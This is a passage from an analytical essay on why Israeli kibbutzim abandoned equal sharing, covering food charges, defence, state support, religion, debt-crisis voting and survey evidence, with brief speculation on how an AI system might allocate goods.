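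Charges also changed who came to eat. Dagan and Mishmar divided the dining room budget among their members and charged for food, with a subsidised rate for members and a full rate for everyone else. Demand fell, and both kibbutzim stopped serving weekday dinners and Saturday meals. Outside caterers later took over. They improved the food but raised prices, which annoyed members who had never managed a household budget. One man at Mishmar said that only the elderly still came before the change, and that charging had brought young people back. A woman there said that members used to have little choice of food but that the dining room had mattered to them.

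Charging for food gave members some privacy as well as a reason to save. They no longer had to justify taking food home, because once they had paid for a box of chicken, it was nobody else's business whether they ate it, froze it or gave it to the dog.

An allowance based on household size, however, doesn't account for other differences in need. A family of four with a sick child may need heating all day, while another family of four is out at work and school. If both receive 500 shekels, the first family has to pay for the extra heating itself or ask for more money, and somebody then has to judge the request.

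### Charges usually came before unequal pay

According to Palgi, kibbutzim replaced free supply with budgets from the late 1980s to about 2000, and unequal pay became common only after that. Avieli likewise reports that the dining room was often the first part of a kibbutz to start charging, and that unequal pay usually came next. At Degania, members had paid for their own electricity for some years before they voted to change their pay, according to the Sunday Observer's *Israel's oldest kibbutz votes for privatisation* (2007).

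Not every kibbutz followed this order. Eight families at Kibbutz Snir threatened to leave because everyone received the same pay. The Independent reported that in response, members decided to introduce wage scales together with charges for food, electricity, education and even health.

Many kibbutzim also stopped at the first stage, at least for a time. The Forward's *The Kibbutz at 100* reported that members paid for dining room meals at half of the collective kibbutzim in 2010. In 2018, Mashabei Sade charged for food, cars and laundry but gave its doctor and its kitchen hand the same allowance. The 2010 figure cannot show how likely a kibbutz was to adopt unequal pay after introducing charges, because kibbutzim that had adopted it were no longer counted as collective.

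Some veterans believed that one change would bring about another. A member of Mishmar remembered her father warning that self-service would lead to private kettles, then gas stoves, then the end of the dining room. One possible reason, from a comment in the Wisconsin notes, is that people may take less care of what they still share once they own some things privately. But debt could have led kibbutzim to adopt both charges and unequal pay, without either causing the other. Debt can't fully explain the charges, though, because Dagan and Mishmar were relatively well off when they introduced them. Charging might even have prolonged equal pay in some places by removing the kind of waste that made Amnon angry.

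### What an AI allocator could do better

None of this evidence involves AI, so its implications for an AI allocator are inferences. Such a system would have the least to do where goods were cheap. If a meal cost almost nothing to produce, ten packets of schnitzel in a freezer would hardly matter. Judging needs would matter most for land, energy and whatever else remained scarce.

An AI system could handle more requests than a committee. If each request took ten minutes, a million would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 83 committees sitting 2,000 hours each. A country could pay for that, so the main gains from AI would be speed and lower cost. AI forecasts of how many people will come to lunch could also let kitchen staff cook less, but they would not stop diners from taking food and throwing it away.

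Consistency is a more important advantage. An auditor could change the name on a thousand requests and check whether the system's answers changed, which nobody could do with a committee of neighbours. But if developers trained the system on a committee's past decisions, it could learn the committee's favouritism. And a system that estimated medical need from past spending would underestimate the needs of people who had never managed to see a doctor.

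People would still have reasons to overstate their needs. Suppose a false claim brings someone a benefit worth *g*, and a person caught making one loses the benefit and pays a penalty worth *F*. If the system checks a fraction *p* of claims and its checks are always right, lying does not pay as long as

*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*).

If the benefit and the penalty are both 100, the system has to check half of all claims to deter false ones. With a penalty of 400, it has to check only a fifth, and with no penalty, all of them. AI could make frequent checks practical, which would allow milder penalties.

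The formula fails when checks make mistakes. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 claims are false, and the system flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 45 false claims and about 48 honest ones, so a severe penalty would fall on more honest people than liars. Pain, loneliness and the need for quiet are especially hard to verify, because a person who exaggerates them may leave the same records as one who does not.

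More accurate checks would usually require more personal data, such as medical files, purchases or hourly electricity use. Kibbutz neighbours learned a great deal about each other, but they saw only part of each other's lives and forgot much of what they saw. A database can hold far more and keep it indefinitely. Some people might still prefer giving it their data to explaining an illness to someone they would meet at dinner.

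O'Neill and colleagues hope that AGI could understand people's needs better than existing institutions do. It might do this by observing how people behave instead of asking them what they need, but people would then have a reason to change their behaviour. For example, if the system gave lakeside houses to keen swimmers, many applicants would take up swimming to qualify.

The bicycle dispute at Mashabei Sade was about whether a gift to one child should belong to all the children. Better information would not have settled it, because everyone already knew who had received the bicycle and that the other children had none. An AI system could apply either answer perfectly, but somebody would first have to choose one.

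### Ten lakeside houses

Suppose a community owns ten lakeside houses, and a hundred households apply to live in them for a year. The households have equal budgets and no other wealth. Twenty of them would each give up to 50 units of their budget for a house. The other eighty would each give no more than 10.

Under equal chances, the community draws ten names. Each household has a 10% chance, so on average two houses go to keen households and eight to the rest. The community could also let households take turns, which would give each one a house for one year in ten.

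If the community allocates houses by stated need and everyone is honest, only the twenty keen households claim a strong need, and each has an even chance of a house. But any of the other eighty households can raise its chance from zero to almost a half by making the same claim. If all eighty do so, the result is the same as a lottery, with added paperwork. Suppose an AI system catches three-quarters of the false claims and never rejects an honest one. That leaves twenty false claims and twenty honest ones, so on average five houses go to keen households.

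Under bidding, the ten highest bidders receive the houses, and each pays the eleventh-highest bid. The community shares the proceeds equally among all hundred households. A household can't gain by bidding more or less than the house is worth to it, apart from a negligible effect on its share of the proceeds. The twenty keen households therefore all bid 50, and a draw decides which ten of them win. The winners pay 500 units in total, so every household receives 5.

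The table gives the average gain per household, measured in units of its budget.

| Rule | Houses that go to keen households | Gain for a keen household | Gain for another household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stated need, everyone honest | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Stated need, everyone claims | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stated need, three-quarters of false claims caught | 5 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| Equal budgets with bidding | 10 | 5 | 5 |

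Bidding gives all ten houses to the people who value them most, without anyone having to ask about their lives. But keen households gain no more on average than they would from a lottery, because they bid against each other until the price equals what a house is worth to them. The other households gain the most from bidding, through their share of the proceeds. Keen households do best when the community allocates houses by stated need and everyone is honest, so they have the strongest reason to want good checks on what people claim.

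The results change if needs differ as well as tastes. Suppose one applicant uses a wheelchair, and the lakeside houses are the only ones without steps. Each household has a budget of 100, but this applicant must spend 60 on care and can bid at most 40. The houses go to people who bid 50 because they like the view. The community could give the applicant a larger budget or reserve a house, but it would first have to decide that step-free access counts as a need and the view does not, and check who qualifies.

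A simple computer program could run the lottery or rank the bids. An AI system would make a difference mainly when the community tried to take need into account, and its checks would have to be good enough to justify the loss of privacy.

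## Defence, state support and religious commitment

Equal sharing may also have depended on conditions largely unrelated to pay or property. Kibbutz members guarded contested frontiers, Zionist institutions and later the state gave them land and credit, and in 16 kibbutzim the members were Orthodox Jews who prayed together. These conditions could have kept members sharing even where the kibbutz had too little common wealth to keep them doing so, or could have helped create that wealth.

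### Guard duty as a common good

In *Collective Defense by Common Property Arrangements*, Diao (2020) argues that equal sharing helped kibbutzim defend themselves. A sentry protects everyone, including people who never stand guard, so members are tempted to leave the job to others.

In Diao's model, each of N members divides their effort between producing food and defending the community. Enemies destroy some of the food, defence reduces the loss, and all members bear the remaining loss equally. Let *f* be the food that one more hour in the fields produces, and *d* the total damage that one more hour of guard duty prevents.

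- The community as a whole gains from the extra guard duty if *d* > *f*.
- A member who keeps their own food will do it only if *d*/N > *f*.
- A member who shares all food equally will do it if *d*/N > *f*/N, which is the same as *d* > *f*.

Suppose a kibbutz has 100 members, an hour's farming produces 10 (*f*), and an hour's guarding is worth 50 to the kibbutz as a whole (*d*). With private incomes, a member gets 10 from an hour's farming and 0.5 from an hour's guarding, so nobody guards. With equal sharing, the member gets 0.1 from farming and 0.5 from guarding, so the member guards, which is also best for the kibbutz. If peace lowers *d* to 5, the member's share from guarding falls to 0.05 and the member farms again.

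The drawback of equal sharing is that the most productive farmers have less food than if they kept their own. As the danger recedes, members spend more time producing food, and the most productive give away more of it. Eventually a majority votes for private incomes. Diao therefore predicts that kibbutzim in safer places gave up equal sharing first.

Members in the model cannot choose to rest. If the member in the example valued an hour in bed at 2, they would prefer it to both farming and guarding under equal sharing, and the kibbutz would get neither. Diao suggests that kibbutz customs closed off such alternatives. Members discouraged private kettles, which would have drawn people back to their rooms, and communal children's houses freed mothers for guard duty. A village could also draw up a guard rota and punish anyone who missed a turn, without pooling its income. Diao answers that the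 village could get people to their posts this way but could not easily stop them from dozing there.

### Kibbutzim on the frontier

Before independence in 1948, the Jewish National Fund, which bought land for Jewish settlement, could decide which groups to send to dangerous places. Kibbutzim made up 46 of the 92 rural settlements founded before the Arab revolt of 1936–39, and 39 of the 53 founded during it.

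In the doctoral thesis *Collective Defense by Common Property*, Diao (2021) used the terrain to work out the easiest routes for an army from each border to the port of Haifa. Among the 166 settlements founded before independence within 4 km of these routes, those nearer the border were more likely to be kibbutzim. Being 48 km farther from the border lowered the probability by 21 percentage points. Among settlements founded after 1948, when Israel had a regular army, distance from the border no longer made a clear difference.

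Kibbutzim also fought hard in the 1948 war. At Yad Mordechai, 110 members and two squads of soldiers delayed the Egyptian advance by at least four days before retreating.

This is good evidence that Zionist leaders trusted kibbutzim to hold the frontier, but equal pay may not have been the reason. Many early members were young and single and had trained together in youth movements. They might have fought just as well for a community with private incomes. Diao acknowledges the problem and calls the members' characteristics and the sharing rule "inseparable".

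### Did safer kibbutzim change first?

The dates of the pay reforms allow a more direct test. Diao measured the danger to each of 223 secular kibbutzim by the number of civilians killed in attacks nearby over six years, adjusted for population density. The 2020 paper covers 1,259 attacks and 1,128 deaths between 1986 and 2014. The thesis uses another database, which covers 244 attacks and 847 deaths between 1989 and 2014.

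Simply comparing attacks with pay reform could mislead, because a new government might both suppress attacks and encourage reform. Diao therefore also used rainfall at the nearest Palestinian refugee camp, reasoning that drought worsens water shortages in the camps, residents blame Israeli control of the water, and attacks nearby increase. This analysis uses only the part of the violence that rainfall predicts, because a kibbutz's pay rules cannot affect the rain.

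The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more deaths within 20 km, after adjusting for other characteristics of the kibbutzim.

| Method | 2020 paper | 2021 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | Rate of reform 13% lower, but only weakly significant | No clear effect |
| Using rainfall | Rate of reform 78% lower | Yearly chance of reform about 17 percentage points lower |

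Support for the theory comes almost entirely from the rainfall method. In the thesis, three of the five simple estimates have the wrong sign, and none differs clearly from zero. In the 2020 paper, the simple effect disappears when Diao counts deaths within 30 or 40 km.

The rainfall estimates also look too large. Kibbutzim that had not yet reformed had, on average, a 4.8% chance of doing so in any year, so a typical kibbutz's chance could not have fallen by 17 percentage points. The thesis reports a fall of 6.6 points because it uses a smaller standard deviation than the one in its own data summary, but even that is more than 4.8 points.

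Drought could also have affected kibbutzim in other ways, such as by damaging their crops. Diao adjusts for rainfall at each kibbutz, but a kibbutz and a camp in the same region have similar weather, so the effects of rainfall at the two places are hard to separate. The data also cover only 27 camps, and the six-year rainfall totals overlap, so there are far fewer independent weather records than observations.

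Guard duty by members could probably have prevented few of these deaths, because only two of the attacks took place inside a kibbutz and by the 1990s the army was responsible for defending the country. If danger preserved equal sharing, it may have done so by strengthening members' commitment. *The Kibbutz and the State*, in the Jewish Review of Books, quotes Shlomo Ne'eman, a veteran member: "There is no limit to the efforts people devote to a national matter." He saw no such dedication to social goals. This explanation also predicts that safer kibbutzim would change first, even if equal pay did not improve anyone's incentive to stand guard.

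The theory predicts that fewer kibbutzim would abandon equal sharing after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Yet the number with equal sharing for all members fell by four in 2025. This is weak evidence against the theory, since those four may be in safer areas or may have begun the change years earlier.

In Diao's results, danger may have added to the influence of wealth, but it does not replace it. In the simple comparison in the 2020 paper, each step up a four-step scale of economic strength lowered the rate of reform by about 24%. Belonging to the more socialist Artzi movement lowered it by about 35%, although that estimate is less certain. Both effects remain when Diao uses rainfall.

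The two theories conflict more over why people shared in the first place. Abramitzky treats equal sharing as a form of insurance. Diao objects that members rotated jobs and learned similar skills, which made them poor insurers of one another, and that the moshavim, villages where families owned their farms individually, never adopted equal sharing. The objection about skills is only partly convincing, because people with the same skills can still insure each other against illness or injury.

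Danger also gives people a reason to leave. An engineer in a border kibbutz could find higher pay and more safety in Tel Aviv. Equal sharing might make the remaining members better guards, but it would not help the kibbutz keep the engineer.

### Land, credit and political backing

Zionist leaders had good reason to pay for the kibbutzim's work on the frontier. During the Arab revolt, Kibbutz Hulda had 66 members and posted 18 guards a night. The Jewish Agency, which represented the Jewish community in Palestine, leased it extra land, including a citrus grove. In an article summarised in Legal History Blog's *Muchlinski on property rights in Palestine* (2021), David Muchlinski argues that a developing state can sensibly delegate important functions to smaller bodies in this way, which would make the support partly payment for a service.

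*The Rise and Fall of the Kibbutzim* (Klein, 2025), a student conference paper, makes the stronger claim that subsidies kept an inefficient system going and that their loss was the main cause of its decline. Klein cites earlier research by Demalach that support was greatest in the 1920s, from 1936 to 1949 and in the early 1970s, when Zionist leaders wanted to settle remote or insecure areas. But Klein gives no figures for the subsidies, so readers cannot tell whether they were large enough to have kept the system going.

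The kibbutzim lost their special role when the state took over immigration, settlement and defence after 1948, long before they gave up equal pay. The Labour party, their main ally, lost power in 1977. Diao links that defeat to improved security, which led voters to care more about domestic issues. In 1981 Menachem Begin, who had become prime minister after Labour's defeat, publicly compared a kibbutz member at a swimming pool to an American millionaire. Kibbutz economists responded with figures to show that the kibbutzim had no economic privileges.

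After the kibbutzim lost political backing in 1977, their membership kept growing until about 1990, and Diao dates the first full pay reforms to 1995. This suggests that political backing was not essential to equal sharing. Cheap credit may explain part of the delay, since high inflation kept eroding the kibbutzim's debts until 1985. When inflation ended, they lost this support and much of their wealth at once, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate.

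State support did not end completely, either. The debt settlements of 1989 and 1996 cancelled large sums, partly at the government's expense, and may have saved many kibbutzim from bankruptcy. Even so, most kibbutzim gave up equal pay while these agreements were still in force.

Kibbutz members had above-average living standards, but this does not show how well they would have lived without aid. Suppose the average Israeli lives on 100. Kibbutz members could reach 110 by producing that much themselves, or by producing 95 and receiving land and credit worth another 15.

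Moshavim are a more useful comparison because Zionist institutions also gave them land, but their members kept separate incomes. Support for rural settlement was therefore not enough to produce equal sharing, although it may have helped communities that already wanted to share.

State support also fits easily into Abramitzky's model as a source of common wealth. In the earlier example, a kibbutz needs 30 per head to keep its high earners. One with assets of 20 and outside support worth 15 has enough, but it falls below the threshold when the support ends. Support helps keep members only if they lose it by leaving. Cheap land for the kibbutz meets that condition, but a grant that people could take to the city would not.

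All kibbutzim lost their political ally in the same election, which could help explain why so many changed how they paid members in the same period. That loss cannot explain why some kept equal sharing, unless those kibbutzim had depended less on state support or had more wealth of their own. The evidence that wealth had an effect is stronger, because Abramitzky could compare individual kibbutzim.

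### Prayer and cooperation

Religious commitment might sustain sharing because frequent rituals can strengthen people's loyalty to the group and keep out applicants who only want its benefits. Suppose a low earner would gain 20 a year from joining a kibbutz. If a nonbeliever would have to be paid 30 a year to accept daily prayer, only believers will apply. A religious kibbutz would then have less adverse selection without testing anyone's motives.

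*Does It Pay To Pray?* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003) tested the link between ritual and cooperation with an experiment in religious and secular kibbutzim. Each participant was paired with an anonymous member of the same kibbutz, and the two drew on a common resource. Each person did better by taking more, but the pair did better if both held back. The researchers also asked participants how often they took part in religious and secular rituals.

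A simple game of this kind shows the conflict. Two people can take money from a pot of 100 shekels, and whatever they leave grows by half before they divide it equally. If both take 50, each ends up with 50. If neither takes anything, each gets 75. But if one takes 50 and the other takes nothing, the first gets 87.50 and the second 37.50.

Men in religious kibbutzim cooperated more than religious women, secular men or secular women. The difference came from men who attended synagogue every day; those who went less often were no more cooperative than religious women. A related account, *Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Sosis and Ruffle, 2004), reports that men who joined communal prayers three times a day cooperated more than any other group.

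Comparing men with women is informative because Orthodox Judaism places most duties of communal prayer on men. Men and women in the same kibbutz share its wealth, debts and pay rules, so none of these can easily explain the gap between them. But the men who chose to pray every day may already have been more committed to the community. The later journal version of the study, Ruffle's *Does It Pay To Pray?*, lists both this kind of selection and an effect of ritual itself as possible explanations for the link.

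The experiment also measured restraint in a short game, not support for equal pay. Restraint matters when people share a dining room or a supply of electricity, but it may have less influence on whether a daily worshipper accepts a much higher salary elsewhere.

Ruffle and Sosis cite a study of 200 American communes of the 19th century, in which religious communes were two to four times more likely than secular ones to survive each year. Further research found that communes that demanded more of their members were also more successful. However, these communes differed in many ways besides religion, and a commune's survival does not show that it kept equal pay.

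Religious kibbutzim are a poor test of this pattern because they largely escaped the debt crisis. Ruffle and Sosis cite evidence that these kibbutzim had been more successful economically, and suggest that cooperation was the reason. If so, religion helped create the common wealth that later discouraged people from leaving. But if religious kibbutzim were merely luckier or borrowed more cautiously, faith may have contributed little.

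Most of them have now adopted unequal pay as well. Three were still collective or intermediate at the end of 2025, only about one more than there would be at the secular rate. Religious commitment and sound finances may have delayed unequal pay, but together they did not prevent it in most cases.

### Without rivals or patrons

None of these studies examined AI, so this is an inference. A worldwide AI-run allocation would have no rival group to defend itself against and no outside government to subsidise it. Kibbutzim had both rivals and outside support for much of the time that they shared equally. If these helped to sustain equal sharing, the kibbutz record may make a worldwide scheme look more stable than it would be.

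Loyalty might also be harder to extend to everyone. In an experiment reported in *Cooperation and the In-Group-Out-Group Bias* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003), kibbutz members cooperated more than city residents only when they played with other kibbutz members, according to Diao's account. A shared danger such as a pandemic might unite people without a human enemy, but the kibbutz evidence cannot show whether it would. A scheme confined to one country would be closer to the kibbutz case, because the country could still have foreign rivals and allies.

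## How equal pay lost its members' consent

Members voted to end equal pay, one kibbutz at a time, after debt and the loss of political allies had put pressure on it. Each vote needed a large majority.

### Two years of debate, then a vote

Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism*, collected dates from 50 kibbutzim and found that intensive debate began, on average, two years before the new pay system. The change required a 75% majority, so a kibbutz where 70% of voters wanted market wages went on sharing equally. Equal pay could therefore last for some time after most members had turned against it.

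Once some kibbutzim introduced differential salaries, others followed quickly. In *Lessons from the Kibbutz as a Real Utopia*, the sociologist Uriel Leviatan puts the share that had them at 6% in 1996, 21% in 1999, 52% in 2002 and 71% in 2005. Members who voted later could see how the change had worked elsewhere.

Degania, the first kibbutz, had 320 members when it voted in February 2007 to make unequal salaries permanent. According to Ynetnews' *Oldest kibbutz succumbs to privatization*, members had agreed about a year earlier to try the new system before deciding. During the trial they received different salaries in private accounts and paid the kibbutz for services. The change then passed with 85% of the votes cast.

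The trial let members compare two systems they had lived under. It also gave high earners a year to get used to salaries that a no vote would then have taken away. A no vote at the start would have taken nothing from anybody.

Older members disagreed about the result. In The Times article *After nearly a century, Israel's first kibbutz calls time on communism*, Eliezer Gal, aged 82, said that life had become more comfortable and independent, and that he was "only surprised that it survived for so long". Nirit Hadar, who had lived there for 27 years, complained to Ynetnews that the dining hall was empty and that "Degania is no longer a kibbutz".

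At Kibbutz Ga'ash, which voted the same year, the 83-year-old founding member Yossi Katz planned to vote yes. He told JTA he had concluded that "humans are egoists". A retired founder had little to gain from wages based on work, so his vote probably reflected a change of belief more than self-interest. Sharon Tirosh, the kibbutz's director of human resources, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel's utopian communes give in to modern stresses* that a neighbour who worked less earned the same as she did, and that members learned early that "there's no point in being terribly successful".

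The blog post *tale of two deganias* (2010) describes Degania as relatively wealthy, thanks to a factory that makes diamond-cutting tools, so poverty does not explain why it gave up equal sharing. It says the neighbouring Degania B was struggling and had kept equal sharing. One pair cannot outweigh Abramitzky's comparison of 184 kibbutzim, but it shows how far a single kibbutz could depart from the general pattern.

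### How the crisis changed voting

To test whether the debt crisis weakened members' belief in socialism, Abramitzky and colleagues examined national election results from 1977 to 2019 in 149 secular kibbutzim with their own polling stations. They compared kibbutzim by the severity of the crisis, using the 1994 grouping and the 1995 credit rating described earlier. A vote for a left-wing party is only a rough sign of support for equal pay, but unlike surveys of members, election results go back to before the crisis.

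| Severity of the crisis (1994 grouping) | Left vote, 1977–84 | Left vote, later elections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or moderate | 90.4% | 67.4% | −23.0 points |
| Mild or none | 90.8% | 70.1% | −20.7 points |

The left lost more than 20 points in both groups, and the two declines differed by only 2.3 points. The researchers then compared the hardest-hit kibbutzim with those that had escaped the crisis, adjusting for how each had voted in 1977. The left's share fell 4.9 points more in the hardest-hit kibbutzim based on the 1994 grouping, and 6.0 points more based on the credit rating, each with a standard error of about 1.8. Right-wing parties gained about 3 points, roughly doubling their original share, and turnout did not change.

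The study's main result is that the crisis added about 18 votes for parties of the centre and right for every 100 left-wing votes. This ratio sounds larger than a 5-point loss for the left because it rises more steeply as the left weakens. If 70 of 100 voters choose the left, there are 43 other votes for every 100 left-wing ones. If five of those 70 switch, there are 54. From an even split, the same switch would raise the figure from 100 to 122.

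The effect grew with time and was still visible more than 20 years after the crisis ended. Newcomers do not seem to explain it, because the effect was at least as large in kibbutzim that never built neighbourhoods for non-members.

The comparison measures only the extra effect of a severe crisis. It cannot show how the crisis affected all members, who saw their movement come close to bankruptcy. It also leaves out whatever was weakening the left across Israel, where the two main left-wing parties fell from 56 of the 120 seats in parliament in 1992 to 6 in 2020. Differences in debt therefore do not explain most of the left's decline in the kibbutzim.

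Abramitzky and colleagues consider three readings of the extra shift:

- Members lost faith in socialism because it seemed to have failed.
- Members cared less about socialist economics and so began to vote on other issues, such as security.
- Members stopped trusting the leaders of the left-wing parties.

The researchers prefer the first explanation but do not rule out the others. In surveys from 2002 to 2005, members of hard-hit kibbutzim were no more pessimistic than others about peace with the Palestinians, so the crisis had probably not changed their views on security. But it could have led them to give their existing views more weight when voting. The researchers tested whether the shift was larger in kibbutzim that were pessimistic about peace, but the result depended on how they measured the crisis. Narrow self-interest is an unlikely motive, since the left was more willing to rescue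 the kibbutzim.

### Trust returned, but belief did not

The University of Haifa's kibbutz institute has surveyed members in most years since 1989. Abramitzky and colleagues combined three questions into an index of support for market pay: whether people who work more should earn more, whether the kibbutz should privatise, and whether it should pay differential wages. Two other questions measured trust in the kibbutz's economic and social leaders.

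Members of the hardest-hit kibbutzim scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on support for market pay and 0.23 lower on trust than members of kibbutzim that had escaped the crisis. After 2001 the gap in trust disappeared, but the gap in support for market pay remained. It lasted longest among people who were between 15 and 29 during the crisis and faded among those who were already over 45. People who were under 15 at the time showed no effect.

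Debt relief helps to explain why members regained trust in their leaders but not their belief in equal pay. Kibbutzim signed the second debt agreement at different dates from 1997 onward, so the researchers could follow opinion before and after each signing. Among the harder-hit kibbutzim, signing raised trust in leaders by 0.15 standard deviations (standard error 0.06), while support for market pay changed by only −0.03 (standard error 0.05).

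Trust in kibbutz leaders recovered while the left kept losing votes, which is also evidence against the idea that distrust of those leaders drove the change in voting. Distrust of national politicians could have lasted longer, but the surveys did not measure it.

The survey evidence is weaker than the election evidence in one respect. The surveys began after the crisis, so nobody knows what members of the hardest-hit kibbutzim thought about pay before it. The researchers' figures also leave some doubt about their conclusion that these kibbutzim showed no earlier signs of weak ideology. The hardest-hit kibbutzim were 25 percentage points less likely to belong to the more socialist Artzi movement (standard error 15), and they had moved children out of communal sleeping houses about three years earlier than the kibbutzim that escaped (standard error 2.5). Chance could explain either difference,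 but both suggest that the hardest-hit kibbutzim were already less committed. The researchers adjusted for movement membership, which removes part of this problem.

### Opinions during and after the change

Support for market pay was flat in the years before a kibbutz began debating it, so a recent shift in opinion apparently did not prompt the debate. Support rose afterwards, but mostly once the new pay system was in place. The average rise during the debate itself was too small to distinguish from chance.

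Members' ratings of the work ethic in their kibbutz fell during the debate, then recovered after the reform. People may have worked less hard as equal pay lost authority, or supporters of reform may have drawn attention to shirking that had always gone on.

The table compares opinions after the reform with those before the debate, using surveys from 2001 to 2011. Standard errors are in brackets. Some rows combine several questions and others use only one, so figures are comparable across a row but not down a column.

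| Members' view | Standard method | Same method, only kibbutzim that reformed after 2001 | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for market pay | +0.25 (0.06) | +0.26 (0.07) | +0.27 (0.08) |
| Support for equality | −0.29 (0.08) | −0.30 (0.09) | −0.22 (0.11) |
| Support for joint ownership | −0.13 (0.05) | −0.15 (0.06) | −0.12 (0.08) |
| Support for mutual guarantee | +0.01 (0.07) | +0.15 (0.08) | +0.43 (0.12) |
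| Rating of the work ethic | +0.14 (0.07) | +0.20 (0.08) | +0.38 (0.09) |
| Trust in leaders | −0.16 (0.08) | −0.17 (0.08) | −0.09 (0.10) |

The fall in support for equality is consistent, but the estimated rise in support for mutual guarantee, which Abramitzky and colleagues call "Capitalism with Compassion", ranges from nothing to a large increase depending on the method. The standard method partly compares kibbutzim that have just reformed with others that reformed years earlier, which can distort the result if opinions keep changing after a reform. The newer method avoids that comparison, so its estimate deserves more weight. Even so, the rise is much less certain than the fall in support for equality.

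Members may also have changed what they meant by mutual guarantee. In a 2011 survey that Leviatan cites, 63% of members in collective kibbutzim opposed limiting the guarantee, compared with 25% in renewed kibbutzim, where pay was unequal. Many members of renewed kibbutzim were therefore endorsing a more limited guarantee.

The reform also affected how people voted. The left's share of the vote was 4.6 percentage points lower in 43 kibbutzim that had reformed the year before an election than in 41 that reformed the year after one. Elections in Israel often come early and unexpectedly, so kibbutzim could hardly have timed their reforms to fit them. Starting to debate reform, without adopting it, had no effect on voting.

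Abramitzky and colleagues use this figure to estimate how much of the crisis's effect came through the pay reform. A severe crisis raised the chance of reform by 14.5 to 17 percentage points. Multiplying that increase by 4.6 gives a loss of 0.67 to 0.78 points for the left, or 11% to 16% of the crisis's total effect. They attribute the rest to direct disillusionment with socialism, but the calculation shows only that it did not come through the reform. Some of it could have come from members who had stopped trusting left-wing politicians or had begun to vote on security.

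### What members thought in 2026

The most recent survey is Palgi and Orchan's *Public Opinion Survey in the Kibbutzim in 2026*, which the Haifa institute carried out in February. It had 1,963 respondents, 83% of them in renewed kibbutzim. Just over half were 66 or older, and some were residents or candidates rather than members.

Support for markets is still growing. About 52% favour privatising all services, including education and health, up from 30% in 2003. But most respondents want to keep two other parts of the old kibbutz. Some 56% oppose selling the kibbutz's productive assets, although support for selling rose from 17% in 2021 to 24%. And 70% oppose transferring the general meeting's powers to management, up from 61% in 2009.

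Members defend the general meeting even though few feel powerful in it. Only 13% think they have much influence over economic decisions, and 61% think they have little. About 42% have a lot of trust in the economic management, and 27% believe that senior office-holders in their kibbutz abuse their positions for personal gain in more than isolated cases. Such suspicions are a reason to keep the final decision with the members.

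Respondents were moderately confident in mutual guarantee. About 54% expected their kibbutz to look after them if they fell ill, 52% in old age and 39% in financial difficulty. Respondents in collective kibbutzim were more confident of receiving help but also reported more tension and conflict among members.

### Leviatan's dissent

In *Is It the End of Utopia?*, Leviatan (2003) called the economic crisis "only a cover for a much deeper problem", by which he meant a loss of commitment to equality and solidarity. He thought abandoning kibbutz values was part of the damage and did nothing to repair it.

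Leviatan points out that kibbutzim also went through an economic crisis in the late 1950s and kept their principles. In the late 1980s Mishmar HaEmek was in serious trouble, chose collective remedies over privatisation, and became one of the strongest kibbutzim. This is good evidence that a kibbutz could recover without unequal pay, but it doesn't show how often collective remedies worked, because nobody has counted the kibbutzim that tried them and failed.

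In the 2011 survey, 61% of members in collective kibbutzim said their kibbutz was in a good economic situation, compared with 24% in those with unequal pay. Leviatan also concludes from this that economic conditions could not have been the main reason for the change. But the gap is evidence against his conclusion, because if common wealth helps sustain equal sharing, we would expect the richer kibbutzim to have kept it.

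Leviatan also argues that the reforms damaged kibbutz industry. This claim can be tested against his figures for its sales per worker, as a percentage of the level in Israeli industry as a whole. The averages for the last three periods are calculated from his yearly figures.

| Period | Sales per worker (Israeli industry = 100) | Kibbutzim with differential pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–90 | 117 | None |
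| 1991–93 | 104 | None |
| 1994–99 | 89 | Rose to 21% |
| 2000–09 | 89 | Rose to about 75% |

Most of the fall in productivity came when at most a handful of kibbutzim had changed their pay, so differential pay cannot have caused it. Productivity then stayed level while differential pay spread to three-quarters of kibbutzim. There is therefore no sign in these figures that differential pay either hurt or rescued industry.

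Changes in management fit the timing better. Between 1990 and 1999, the share of kibbutzim with boards of directors in their industries rose from 23% to 77%, and factories came to rely much more on hired workers. Leviatan believes these changes wasted the kibbutzim's main advantage, a well-educated workforce used to running things together. But heavily indebted factories also had less money for new machinery, and the figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

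Leviatan's evidence on satisfaction comes from a survey he and a colleague carried out in 2006. In collective kibbutzim, 75% of members were satisfied with kibbutz life, compared with 67% in kibbutzim that had reformed one or two years earlier, 62% after three or four years, and 56% after five or six. The survey compared different kibbutzim at a single date, so it doesn't show that satisfaction fell over time in any of them. Those that reformed first had often suffered most from the crisis, and their members may have been less satisfied to begin with. If satisfaction fell with every year of unequal pay, it should be very low by now, but in Palgi and Orchan's 2026 survey, 67% were satisfied with kibbutz life in general.

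Rising prosperity may have helped. Palgi and Orchan report that the share of respondents who called their kibbutz's economic situation good rose from 27% in 2002 to 52% in 2026.

Leviatan's emphasis on belief is better supported. In surveys of about 5,200 members, those who valued common ownership, direct democracy and equality were more committed to kibbutz life. Commitment was more closely tied to these values than to satisfaction with material living standards. The link with values is partly built into the questions, since somebody who wants common ownership will prefer a kibbutz to a city. In a study of 550 members, the commitment of strong believers in equality depended less on how well their kibbutz was doing (a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.48 for others). If the two groups were about the same size, chance could explain that difference.

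He blames the loss of belief on education. Kibbutzim assumed that children who grew up with equality would come to believe in it, so they made little effort to teach the case for it. In his hypothetical example, half of each generation becomes committed and the other half leaves, so only a quarter of the potential members remain after two generations and an eighth after three.

The 2025 study supports part of this account. The left vote fell by more than 20 points even where the crisis was mild, so belief was weakening for reasons other than local debts. But Leviatan treats belief and economic hardship as competing explanations, while the study suggests that hardship also weakened belief. Members who voted for unequal pay because they had lost their convictions may have lost them partly because of the debt.

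### If an AI system divided the goods

Nobody has tested these findings on an AI system, so applying them to AI-run allocation is an inference. It assumes people would judge a sharing rule partly by how they had fared under it, as kibbutz members seem to have done.

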